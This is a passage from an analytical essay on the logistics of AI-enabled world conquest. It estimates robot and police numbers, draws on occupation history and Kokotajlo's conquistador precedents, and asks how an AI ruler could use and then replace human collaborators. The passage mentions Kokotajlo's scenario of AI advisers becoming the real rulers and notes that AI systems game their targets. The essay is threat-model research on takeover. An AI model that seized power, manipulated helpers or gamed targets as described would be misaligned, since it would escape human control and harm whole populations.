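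The pool has to be five times the deployed force because soldiers need time at home between tours. If a share *f* of an army is deployed and each tour lasts *t* months, a soldier has *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* months between tours. On six-month tours, soldiers get 24 months to rest and retrain if a fifth of the army is away, but only 12 if a third is away. Quinlivan expected the faster pace to drive people out of the army. He calculated that holding one city of a million people with a force of 10 per 1,000 residents could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. He concluded that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise.

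### How far to trust the figure of 20

The figure has not stood up well. McGrath, in *Troop Density*, found questionable assumptions behind it and estimated about 13 per 1,000 from his own study of seven operations. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, writing in *Security Studies* in 2011, found little support for any fixed threshold. The US military dropped its benchmarks for force levels when it revised its manuals in 2013 and 2014, according to Small Wars Journal.

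The size of the force still seems to matter. The Dupuy Institute's *How Many Troops Are Needed To Defeat An Insurgency?* collects summaries of research from the 2000s. The studies asked different questions and used different methods, but all found some relation between the number of troops and the outcome. That relation is hard to interpret because governments send more troops to harder wars, which may make a large force look less useful than it was.

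The ratio for Malaya also depends heavily on which forces are counted. Nearly two-thirds of the 111,000 were police and special constables, and the regular troops alone came to about 7 per 1,000. Including the Home Guard, many of whose members were unarmed or inactive at any given time, raises the ratio to about 58.

A world ruler would probably need about 20 soldiers per 1,000 people in places where many people resist, and about 2 per 1,000 where hardly anyone does. Some empires, including the British in India, managed with fewer than 2 per 1,000.

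### The calculation for the whole world

At 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 people, holding a world of 8.2 billion would take 164 million. This is nearly half the population of the United States and several times the size of all the world's armed forces combined. If they were foreigners serving in rotation, as in the calculation for Iraq, the ruler would need a pool of 820 million, or one person in ten. An actor could not do this with only its own citizens.

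Machines would not have to be rotated home and could not resign, but they would still need charging and repair. Suppose each of the 164 million is a post to be filled day and night, and each machine is on duty half the time and lasts five years. The ruler would then need two machines per post and would have to replace a fifth of them every year.

| Force per 1,000 | Posts | Machines | Replacements a year |
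|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 164 million | 328 million | 66 million |
| 5 | 41 million | 82 million | 16 million |
| 2 | 16 million | 33 million | 7 million |

The world's factories build roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so they already produce complicated machines in such numbers, but not robots. Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 were probably in the low tens of thousands, and most military ground robots are small vehicles that could not search a building or make an arrest. The force in even the lowest row of the table would require several hundred times the 2025 output of humanoids, and those robots could not reliably replace a police officer.

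Output could grow quickly, though. Starting from 20,000 robots a year, a manufacturer that doubled its output every year would have built 328 million after about 14 years. If output doubled every three months, it would take about four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research would probably lead to explosive industrial expansion as well as faster science, but it expects less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Learning to build a robot that works for years in mud, heat and crowds seems to require such experiments. Today's output is therefore a good guide to what an actor could do if it won a war next year, but not to what would be possible ten years into such an expansion.

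In one respect, the table probably overstates how many machines are needed, because Quinlivan counted everyone on the payroll, including soldiers who were off duty. If a soldier works 60 hours a week and a machine works 84, about 117 million machines could match the hours of 164 million soldiers, and 23 million of them would have to be replaced each year. This assumes that an hour of a machine's work is as useful as an hour of a soldier's.

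No ruler would spread the force evenly, either. If a tenth of the world's population needed 20 posts per 1,000 people and the rest needed only 2, the average would be 3.8, or 31 million posts in total. With two machines for each post, that is 62 million machines. The saving depends on resistance not spreading. If it spread to half the population, the requirement would triple to about 90 million posts, probably faster than factories could build the extra machines, so a cautious ruler would want a large reserve.

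The force would also have to stay in place for years. Belton quotes James Dobbins, a colleague of Quinlivan's, as saying that none of the postwar nation-building efforts he studied succeeded in less than seven years. Those efforts aimed at democracy, and a dictator might settle for less. But if the machines last five years, a ruler would have to replace the whole force at least once within seven years.

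### Whether machines can do the soldier's job

All these figures assume that a machine can take the place of a soldier. There is historical evidence that armies with more machines do worse against insurgents. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and in each the rebels fought as guerrillas, using hit-and-run attacks while seeking support among the population. Great powers defeated the insurgents in about 81 per cent of cases before the First World War, but in only 40 per cent afterwards. The success rate of other states fell about as much.

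Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this to how armies are supplied. A nineteenth-century army bought, requisitioned or stole most of its food from the people around it, so its soldiers learned the local language, who was feuding with whom, and who might be willing to help. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and travels in vehicles, so it has much less contact with the inhabitants. As a result, it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, punishes the wrong people, and may drive more of them into the insurgency.

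To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each state's army by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war. They had this figure for 167 of the wars since 1918. The least mechanised quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had between 11 and 108. The expected chance of victory was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised quarter than for the least, after allowing for terrain, the state's power and foreign support for the rebels, among other factors.

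The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 7 per cent reduction to an 89 per cent one. For wars since 1945, it extends to 116 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. The measure also describes the whole army before the war, so an army might own thousands of tanks but send few to fight the guerrillas. Highly mechanised armies may also differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Lyall and Wilson also compared how two American divisions, one with many vehicles and one with few, gathered information in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Such a comparison can make the explanation more plausible, but it can't rule out that the two areas already differed.

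It is also unclear what these results imply for robots. Even the most mechanised army in the data had 11 soldiers for every armoured vehicle, so an all-machine force lies far outside that range. For Lyall and Wilson, the main problem with tanks is that they keep armies ignorant, because crews sit inside them and have little reason to talk to anyone. A robot on a street corner, however, could speak to everyone who passed, in their own dialect, and share what it learned with every other robot in the city.

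Lyall and Wilson's own results give this reply some support. In wars since 1945, states did somewhat worse where people in the conflict area spoke more languages, presumably because soldiers found it harder to understand what was going on. An AI that spoke all those languages would not have that difficulty.

But an informant has to want to talk. A villager who tells a patrol where the weapons are hidden has decided that the patrol deserves help, or at least that it can protect him from whoever hid them. People may well be less willing to confide in a foreign ruler's machine than in a policeman they grew up with, even if the machine is good at conversation. In the data, states fighting as foreign occupiers had an expected chance of victory about 59 per cent lower than other states, even after allowing for mechanisation.

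I know of no army that has tried to hold a hostile population with machines that can converse, so there is no direct test. Little has been written on the question either. A Lawfare review of two books on data, AI and war found that surprisingly little of the discussion of new military technology touched on insurgencies, and judged that the definitive work on the subject had yet to appear. One of the books, *Small Wars, Big Data*, has a theory of how information shapes insurgent violence but little about the future. The other, Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, covers autonomous weapons but has little on fighting insurgents.

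An AI could also watch people through cameras and phones instead of patrolling, so it might need fewer machines on the street, though it would still need people or machines to make arrests.

### The people behind the machines

An "unmanned" drone has nobody on board, but it still needs many people on the ground. Keeping a large military drone over one area day and night takes several aircraft, shifts of pilots and sensor operators, launch and landing crews, mechanics, and video analysts. If a robot police force needed similar support crews, a ruler would be replacing soldiers with operators and would gain much less independence than the table suggests.

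The number of people needed depends on how many machines one person can supervise. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one operator's seat filled at all times takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The force of 328 million machines would have 164 million on duty at any moment. If each operator watches 10 machines, the force needs 69 million operators. At 100 machines each, it needs 6.9 million, and at 1,000 each, about 690,000. The number of operators looks small beside an ordinary great power's army only at 1,000 machines each.

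AI could take over much of the watching and steering, which is probably the easiest part of the work to automate. Repairs are harder to automate because they require manual work and spare parts. If one mechanic could keep 100 machines running, the same force would need 3.3 million mechanics. They would have to be spread around the world, because a mechanic in California couldn't fix a patrol robot that breaks down in Lagos.

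The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how quickly machines wear out under attack. Both armies use up small drones like artillery shells, and many of these drones are built to destroy themselves on the target. Ground robots there have mostly carried supplies and wounded soldiers, usually steered remotely by a person. None of these machines could be expected to last close to five years near the front. If the patrol robots in the first row of the table lasted one year, the ruler would have to build 328 million of them a year, more than three times the world's output of motor vehicles.

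An occupied city is usually much less dangerous than a front line, so losses on that scale are unlikely everywhere at once. But even a small share of the population could do serious damage. If one person in 1,000 disabled one machine a month, the ruler would lose about 98 million machines a year, well above the 66 million needed just to replace worn-out ones.

The ruler would have a large advantage over any past occupier, because it would only have to pay to replace the robots it lost. Governments that lose soldiers abroad have to explain the deaths to families and voters, which is one reason they give up on wars they have the means to continue. Resistance that would wear down a human army might therefore fail against robots, provided that the factories kept running and the mechanics came to work. Until robots can repair one another, most of those mechanics will have to come from the population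 the robots are meant to control.

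## Why have small forces ruled large populations, and would an AI need human helpers?

Conquerors short of soldiers and officials have usually relied on the conquered to do most of the work. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, administered India's population of some 300 million. This worked because Indians filled almost every post below them. An AI with too few machines could rule in the same way, but it would depend on its human helpers, as the British did on Indians.

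### How indirect rule works

In what historians call indirect rule, an outside power governs a population through the population's own leaders and institutions. The conqueror leaves most police officers, judges and tax collectors at their posts, because they already know who owns which field and who is likely to cause trouble. It removes or wins over the few people at the top, pays those who stay and threatens those who might leave. It also favours one group, perhaps a minority or a losing faction, which then has to fear what would happen to it if the conqueror left.

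All of this is easier when people believe that resistance is hopeless. Take an official who is deciding whether to serve for another year. He earns *w* if he serves, and the ruler will inflict a punishment worth *P* if he refuses. If the ruler falls, his neighbours will take revenge on him for having served, at a cost to him of *L*, and he thinks this has a probability of *q*. He does better by serving as long as

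*w* + *P* > *qL*.

Suppose the punishment for quitting would cost an official one year's pay, and revenge after the ruler's fall would cost him ten. He then serves until he thinks the ruler has more than a one-in-five chance of falling. Doubling his pay raises that threshold only to three in ten. Each official who quits also makes the ruler's fall more likely, which gives the others a stronger reason to quit. So a ruler may keep its helpers for decades and then lose most of them within days. The formula leaves out habit, conviction and loyalty to colleagues, which also influence real officials.

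### British India

Around 1900, Britain had about 75,000 British and about 150,000 Indian soldiers in India. That was about 0.75 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 0.25 counting only the British. More than 500 princes governed about two-fifths of the territory under British supervision, so Britain did not have to administer it directly. Indian taxpayers paid for the whole army, including the British regiments.

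This dependence had proved dangerous in 1857, when most of the Indian regiments of the Bengal Army mutinied. Indian soldiers then outnumbered British ones by about five to one. Britain regained control with reinforcements from home and with Indian troops who stayed loyal, many of them from Punjab. Afterwards it reduced the ratio to about two to one and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. It still needed Indian soldiers, but it now had a reserve recruited from outside the population it ruled.

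Britain also had to make concessions to keep Indians cooperating, and larger ones when it was in trouble. More than a million Indians served in the First World War and about 2.5 million in the Second. Britain widened the powers of India's elected legislatures in 1919 and 1935, though historians disagree about how much the wars contributed to these reforms. In February 1946, the year before Britain left India, thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders doubted that Indian forces would put down a nationwide revolt.

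### Occupied France

Germany relied on local officials too after it defeated France in 1940. It let a French government at Vichy keep running the ministries and the police. In 1942 Germany had fewer than 3,000 of its own policemen in France, a country of about 40 million people, compared with about 100,000 French policemen. It also had hundreds of thousands of soldiers there, but most were stationed to fight off an Allied landing.

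French police carried out some of the worst crimes of the German occupation. In July 1942 they arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days, and the Germans deported most of them to Auschwitz. The police list had about twice as many names. Many people on it escaped, partly because some officers had warned them, so even a police force that carried out the order delivered fewer people than the Germans had asked for. In August 1944, with Allied armies approaching, the Paris police went on strike and then joined the uprising against the Germans.

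France also paid for its own occupation. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of economic growth to estimate that the payments required a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years, or about three years of normal consumption in total. Wage and price controls and the conscription of workers for German factories made the burden substantially heavier. In return for leaving a French government in place, Germany controlled an industrial economy that the paper describes as nearly as powerful as Germany's own.

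The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* compares these payments with the reparations Germany paid after the First World War, which came to 83 per cent of one year's German output, spread over 1923 to 1931. Vichy paid much more, and much faster. According to the magazine, the economists concluded that this was probably the most a victor can extract while leaving the defeated state intact. Leaving the state intact mattered because French ministries were collecting the money. If Germany had destroyed them, it would have needed its own tax collectors.

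By demanding more, Germany also lost some of the cooperation it relied on. When Vichy began conscripting young men for work in Germany in 1943, many went into hiding, and some of them joined the armed resistance.

### How much a conqueror can take

Liberman (1996) argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* that France was not an isolated case. He compared the German occupations of both world wars with the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate.

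Liberman argued that economic development helps an occupier more than it helps the resistance, because it gives the occupier more ways to apply pressure and the inhabitants more reason to cooperate. City workers need wages, electricity and ration cards, whereas peasants can feed their families without the government for a while. Many scholars had expected development to favour the resistance, because modern populations are nationalistic and well organised.

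Liberman measured the gain from conquest by comparing the rate at which a conqueror extracts resources abroad with the rate at which it mobilises them at home. If a state devotes 60 per cent of its own output to a war and takes 30 per cent of a conquered country's, each unit of the conquered country's output contributes half as much as a unit of its own. Liberman thought that valuing a conquered industrial country at half as much as a committed ally was conservative. The estimate applied only if the occupier was determined, the country was developed enough and the occupier's policies had time to work. Determination is hard to measure separately from the occupation's success, so a defender of the theory could blame almost any failed occupation on a lack of it.

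In *Vassals can be good for you*, the historian Danchev responded by asking whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. None of these was a rich industrial economy, so they don't directly test Liberman's claim. But an actor that wanted the whole world would have to hold such places too, and would probably lose money on them.

### What the conquistadors did with a few hundred men

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish conquests in America to dispute the view that a small AI system would need godlike technology to seize the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Within about two years he had brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

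Both began by capturing the emperor and giving orders through him. In Mexico this lasted until the capital's inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés then built an alliance of peoples who resented Aztec rule. By Kokotajlo's figures, he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so at most about 1 per cent of his army was Spanish.

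In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk to other readers of the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo calls military takeover a diplomatic process. The conqueror has to persuade people to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next battle, since people want to join whichever side they expect everyone else to join. An AI could start small in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one group of people has AI advisers and wins. By the end, the advisers have become the real rulers, and the people who obey them suppress the people who don't.

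One objection is that Cortés and Pizarro did little of this themselves. Native allies did most of the fighting, and they had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. Smallpox killed people on every side during the siege years, and a plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. Matthew Barnett and other readers raised the objection about disease. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the subject.

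His best evidence against the role of disease is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 Afonso had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from plague or civil war. Afonso's success is good evidence that a small force can win battles against large empires, but because he only wanted the ports, it is weak evidence that a small force can rule them.

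Cortés's conquest is a worrying precedent even though he depended on local allies. The Tlaxcalans, his most important partners, could reasonably have thought they were using a small band of foreigners against their old enemy. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region. People who recruit a powerful AI to defeat a rival could make the same mistake.

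The Spaniards took much longer to establish their rule than to defeat the existing rulers. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, another participant pointed out that they didn't speak the local languages at first, so they worked through local elites and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They rewarded the Tlaxcalans with a privileged status. In Peru they ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped, raised a rebellion and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

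In the same discussion, one participant suspected that holding conquered land costs the conqueror as much as it brings in for about a generation. Kokotajlo answered that empires could never have grown if that were usually true. But if each conquest makes the next one easier, somebody should have conquered the whole world by now. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires all stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split up within a generation.

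Kokotajlo thinks larger empires are harder to run because messages take longer to arrive, the people speak more languages, and the rulers have less reason to stay united once their enemies are weak and distant. The British Empire ruled several hundred million people after the invention of the steamship and the telegraph, which is consistent with his point about messages. An AI would have almost no trouble with distance or language, but it isn't clear that it would reduce quarrels among the people it was working for.

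### Iraq after 2003

The United States and its allies took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after they invaded Iraq. In May the head of the occupation authority, Paul Bremer, barred senior members of the former ruling Baath Party from public employment. A week later he dissolved the army. These orders put tens of thousands of officials and, on paper, about 400,000 soldiers out of work. Many had military training and access to weapons, and some joined the insurgency that was spreading by the end of the summer.

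American leaders had expected holding Iraq to be easier than defeating it. Edelstein (2004) recalls in *Occupational Hazards* that General Eric Shinseki told the Senate in February 2003 that the occupation would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that it wasn't logical for the occupation to need as many troops as the war. The occupiers had about 150,000, or 6 for every 1,000 of Iraq's roughly 25 million people. With the 400,000 Iraqis, they would have had 22 per 1,000, slightly more than the ratio Quinlivan used to calculate that Iraq would need 500,000 troops.

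That sum makes the Iraqi army look more useful than it was. Most of its soldiers had already gone home, and Bremer's defenders argue that there was no longer an army to dissolve. Recalling it would also have alarmed the Kurds and many Shia Arabs, whom it had helped to oppress. Purges also don't always end in revolt. The United States barred about 200,000 people from public office in Japan after 1945, though it kept the emperor and most of the bureaucracy. Iraq does show how dangerous it is for a conqueror to dismiss its potential helpers before it has anyone to replace them. An AI that could run the ministries from the first day would not face quite the same choice, but if it dismissed the army, it would still have to deal with several hundred thousand unemployed men who knew how to fight.

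### Why most occupations fail

Edelstein studied 24 completed or long-running occupations since 1815 and judged 7 successes, 4 mixed and 13 failures. All but one of the successes began around the end of the Second World War. He attributes success to three conditions: the population wants help rebuilding, shares an enemy with the occupier, and believes the occupier will leave.

| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
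|---|---|---|---|
| Population wanted help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Population partly wanted help | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population did not want help | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared external threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from groups inside the country | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Credible promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible promise | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No credible promise | 0 | 2 | 10 |

A world ruler would lack most of the advantages on this list. It could not offer protection from a foreign power, as the Americans did against the Soviet Union in West Germany and Japan, because no foreign power would be left. It could not credibly promise to leave, because it would intend to stay. It could offer help with rebuilding, especially if the war had been destructive and the AI was good at running an economy. Perhaps it could also present itself as the only defence against some other AI.

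The pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. Edelstein judged both the conditions and the outcomes himself, and he accepts that success can produce the conditions as well as result from them. The successful occupations of the 1940s also had many things in common besides a fear of the Soviet Union, including total defeat and very large garrisons.

His definition of success is also much stricter than a dictator's would be, because an occupation had to be worth its cost and leave the occupier's interests secure after it ended. Some of the occupations he counts as failures therefore lasted for decades. Britain occupied Egypt for 72 years, despite announcing nearly 120 times in the first 25 that it intended to leave, and Edelstein counts this as a failure. Occupiers who succeeded could go home. By his dates, and counting Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza only up to 2004, the median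 success lasted 7 years and the median failure 12. He also left out cases where the conqueror intended to stay, such as colonies, annexations and wartime occupations like Germany's in France, and these resemble world rule more closely.

According to the Cato Institute's notice for *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein's later book on 26 cases, a successful occupation takes a long and massive commitment, but that commitment tends to provoke nationalist resistance. Discontent then grows in the occupying country, and with it the pressure to withdraw. This pressure helped cause past failures, but a ruler that lost mostly machines would feel less of it.

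Indirect rule, or governing through local people, doesn't reliably overcome resistance. Edelstein found that it had no clear advantage, as the United States used it in Japan, over direct rule, as in the American zone of Germany. In Haiti, which American forces occupied from 1915 to 1934, the local government lacked authority because people saw its leaders as puppets. Indirect rule requires fewer of the occupier's own staff, but the local helpers may lose the standing that made them useful.

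### What an AI would owe its helpers

Human helpers would greatly reduce the number of machines an AI needed. At the ratios of British India, ruling a world of 8.2 billion people would take about 27,000 senior officials, 4 million local soldiers and 2 million of the ruler's own soldiers. If robots replaced those 2 million, at two machines per post as before, the AI would need about 4 million machines. Without human helpers, it would need 33 million even if hardly anyone resisted. The British figures are probably too low for most countries today, because India in 1900 was mostly rural and few of its people could read or had access to the press.

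The ruler would have to protect its helpers from their neighbours and reward them well enough to outweigh the danger. It might easily afford the rewards if the AI had made its economy very productive. Protection would be harder, because collaborators live among the people who hate them. The AI could deal with each helper separately and know what he wanted, what he feared and whom he had offended, which no colonial governor could do for millions of people.

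Helpers could also bargain, but the cost of replacing them would limit what they could ask for, so the ruler could weaken their position without replacing them all. If an AI could do a tax clerk's work for $1,000 a year, the clerk could not hold out for much more than that. A large group that stopped work together would be in a stronger position, because the ruler might not have enough spare machines to replace them. The remaining leverage would belong mostly to people who could organise, and the ruler would have a strong reason to prevent that.

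An AI-backed ruler would also have trouble convincing its helpers that it would keep paying them. Britain needed Indian soldiers for as long as it ruled India, so they could expect their pay and pensions to continue. But a police officer working for an AI that builds a few thousand police robots every month would know roughly when it will no longer need him. He may demand more now, work badly, or join a revolt while he still has a weapon.

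The Ottoman Empire went through something similar with the Janissaries, an old infantry corps that had become a power in its own right. Sultan Selim III began building a modern army in the 1790s, and in 1807 rebellious soldiers, including Janissaries, deposed him. His cousin Mahmud II waited until he had the artillery and much of the public on his side, then destroyed the corps in 1826. Replacing the Janissaries had taken more than thirty years. A ruler with robot factories might replace its armed helpers much faster, but they could still overthrow it before the replacements were ready.

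### What people lose when rulers no longer need them

A ruler that could replace all its helpers would not have to make these bargains. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary governments could also end up in this position, without a conquest. Like Ball, they think people influence the state mainly because it needs their labour, taxes and military service, and less because they vote. Governments built schools because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights because they needed motivated armies. Even dictatorships that invested in education for economic reasons sometimes became democracies about two generations later, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

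Besides refusing orders, soldiers may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI would weaken this restraint on the government too, and could help it stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials would be attractive to rulers who could control them, because they would not take bribes or build their own power bases.

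In their view, paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would not restore people's lost leverage over the state. People would keep their standard of living but depend on the state for it, which would give the state more leverage over them.

As evidence, they also point to oil states, though these still spend some of the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. Countries that are democratic when AI takes over most work might likewise stay democratic. But Norway, like other oil states, still needs people to do its work, so it has never been in the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, where a state no longer depends on its people at all.

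Another reply is that governments have often needed people's labour without serving them. The Spaniards needed native workers and forced them to work, and Germany did the same with the French. People gain from being needed only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. This weakens the historical argument, but it doesn't make the future look better, because a ruler who relies on forced labour has a reason to keep the workers alive, and an AI that didn't need human labour would not have that reason.

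People might also keep control through the AI itself. If the systems that ran the ministries reliably obeyed the law and elected officials, voters would no longer need the threat of a strike. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would work, because politicians would come to rely on AI as the Ming emperors relied on their drafters, even for advice on what the law currently was. That dependence is a serious problem for a democracy. A conquered population would have no votes, so AI that obeyed elected officials would be of little use to it.

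*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming, explicitly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. If mass unemployment led to strikes, sabotage or a change of government, the improvement might slow down or stop while people could still force concessions. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect competition between firms and states to keep AI improving. An actor trying to rule the world would want to get quickly through the period when people can still force concessions, because people have the most reason to use their leverage when they are about to lose it.

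### The helpers who would be hardest to replace

People who refuse to work can hurt a ruler if the ruler would be in trouble before it could replace them. Translators and permit clerks would have little leverage, since an AI could take over their work within days. A teachers' strike would be unpleasant, but a regime could survive it for months.

The people who keep the electricity on would be in a much stronger position, because a power grid can fail within hours and an experienced engineer takes years to train. So would technicians in data centres and chip factories, who are few and have rare skills. These workers would remain hard to replace until machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour.

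While the ruler relied on human soldiers, their commanders would be nearly as important, because they could turn the ruler's own weapons against it. Some local leaders would also be hard to replace, such as mayors, clergy and union officials whose neighbours trust them. An AI could write a mayor's speeches, but it wouldn't have the trust that comes from having grown up in the town.

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and proclaimed a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. A general strike cut off the city's electricity, gas and water, most senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not pay out money. Kapp gave up after four days. His opponents acted together because the legal government was still free and had called for resistance, and because he seemed unlikely to last.

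An established world ruler would leave nobody in a position to make such a call. Technicians might also be slower than soldiers to refuse orders, since keeping the power on helps everyone in the city and not only the regime. French railway workers kept most of the trains running during the German occupation, though some sabotaged the lines. They went on strike across much of the network in August 1944, once it was clear that the Germans were losing France.

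## Could AI do the work of governing the world?

If an AI could have done the jobs of Berlin's senior civil servants, they would have lost most of their leverage over Kapp. Doing such jobs for the whole world would be a huge task, since governments employ about one worker in six, or more than half a billion people. Many of these are teachers, nurses or soldiers, whose work takes more than judgement and paperwork. Many others handle records, payments, permits and inspections, which look much easier to automate.

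### The steps of administration

In most government services, officials find out what is happening, decide what to do, tell someone to do it, check that it happened, and correct mistakes.

To pay a widow's pension, a pension office has to know that she exists, that her husband is dead and where she lives. It works out what she should get and instructs a bank or post office to pay her. Then it has to make sure that the money reaches her and not a nephew who collects it in her name. If the payments stop because a clerk has confused her with another woman, she needs someone who can look into it and correct the mistake.

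AI is best suited to deciding and instructing, which mostly involve text and numbers. Ball's suggestion that AI could run most of the bureaucracy is most convincing for these two steps. Finding out and checking are harder because they depend on observing the physical world. Somebody has to visit the house, or a camera, a phone or an old record has to replace the visit.

Correcting a mistake can be the hardest step. In the 1970s an Indian farmer, Lal Bihari, discovered that he was officially dead. Relatives who wanted his land had bribed an official to record his death, and he didn't get the record changed until 1994. A faster computer would not have helped, because it would have read the same false record. An AI that could talk to his neighbours might have settled the matter in an afternoon, but only if it had some reason to doubt the record.

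Small error rates also add up. If each of the five steps goes right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole service works about 95 per cent of the time. A government that handled one such case per week for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would then get about 21 billion cases wrong every year. Even with 99.99 per cent success at each step, it would get more than 200 million wrong. Human officials make many mistakes too, and people put up with them partly because they can usually complain to someone.

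### Whether a centre can know enough

Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a central authority could run even one country's economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the dispute to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods such as machines would have no genuine prices. A builder choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one compares their costs, which reflect the other uses people have for the steel and concrete. A planner without such prices has no good way to choose.

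Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, the board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers it for anything that piles up, until supply matches demand. Lange later thought that computers had strengthened his case, and wrote in a 1960s essay that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second.

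In 1945, Friedrich Hayek had already asked where the numbers in those equations would come from. Much of what people know is local, changes from day to day or is hard to put into words. A shipping agent knows which lorry is about to leave half empty, and a storekeeper knows what is in the back room. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have this knowledge. Prices give them roughly the information they need about everyone else.

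Soviet planners also had to rely on figures from people who had reasons to lie. A factory manager who said he could make 1,000 tractors would get a target of 1,000, and if he made 1,200, next year's target would go up. So he benefited from understating his factory's capacity before the plan was final and overstating its output afterwards. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

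Honest reports could also mislead the planners if they measured the wrong thing. Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them by weight. In China, false figures helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Local officials exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward, and the state took grain based on those figures.

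An AI could catch some of these lies. It could check satellite pictures to see whether there is cotton in a field, and compare a factory's claimed output with its electricity use. But local managers would still want to look good, and replacing them with AI systems might not end the problem. Systems trained to hit a target also sometimes find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted.

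### How AI could move decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can turn more of what local people know into data that others can use, and because it lets the centre process much more data.

They show this with a model of a company that has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would keep some of the benefit even if she fell out with the chain. Headquarters can add value by coordinating the cafés. As long as the manager's knowledge can't leave her head, the model favours local ownership. Once AI has made that knowledge transferable, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

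λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could get by herself. If she could get half, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 2.5.

With *N* cafés and a headquarters that can only keep track of *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

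Suppose 100 identical cafés have managers who could each get half the value on their own. A headquarters that can follow only 10 of the cafés needs a multiplier of about 15 for this condition to hold. If AI lets it follow all 100, a multiplier of about 1.5 is enough.

Nobody has measured λ or α for a government, so the model shows how AI could favour central control but not how strongly. It also assumes that the managers and headquarters agree on who owns what and then divide the proceeds. A conquered official has made no such agreement and may withhold what he knows.

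Most of the evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields sent each store instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers increased their combined market share from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

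These companies centralised decisions without anything like today's AI, which supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. But Walmart can see what its competitors charge, and it loses customers when it gets something wrong. A world government would have no competitors to learn from. The one AI-run business Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, a small shop that Anthropic let a model manage in 2025, made some very bad decisions and lost money, though newer models would probably do better.

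Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would remain local. AI trained on past data can fail in rare situations, and a machine sometimes has to react before a message could reach the centre and come back. People may also insist on human judges or doctors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But the years after a world conquest would surely be turbulent, and they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

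### Knowledge that more computing power can't supply

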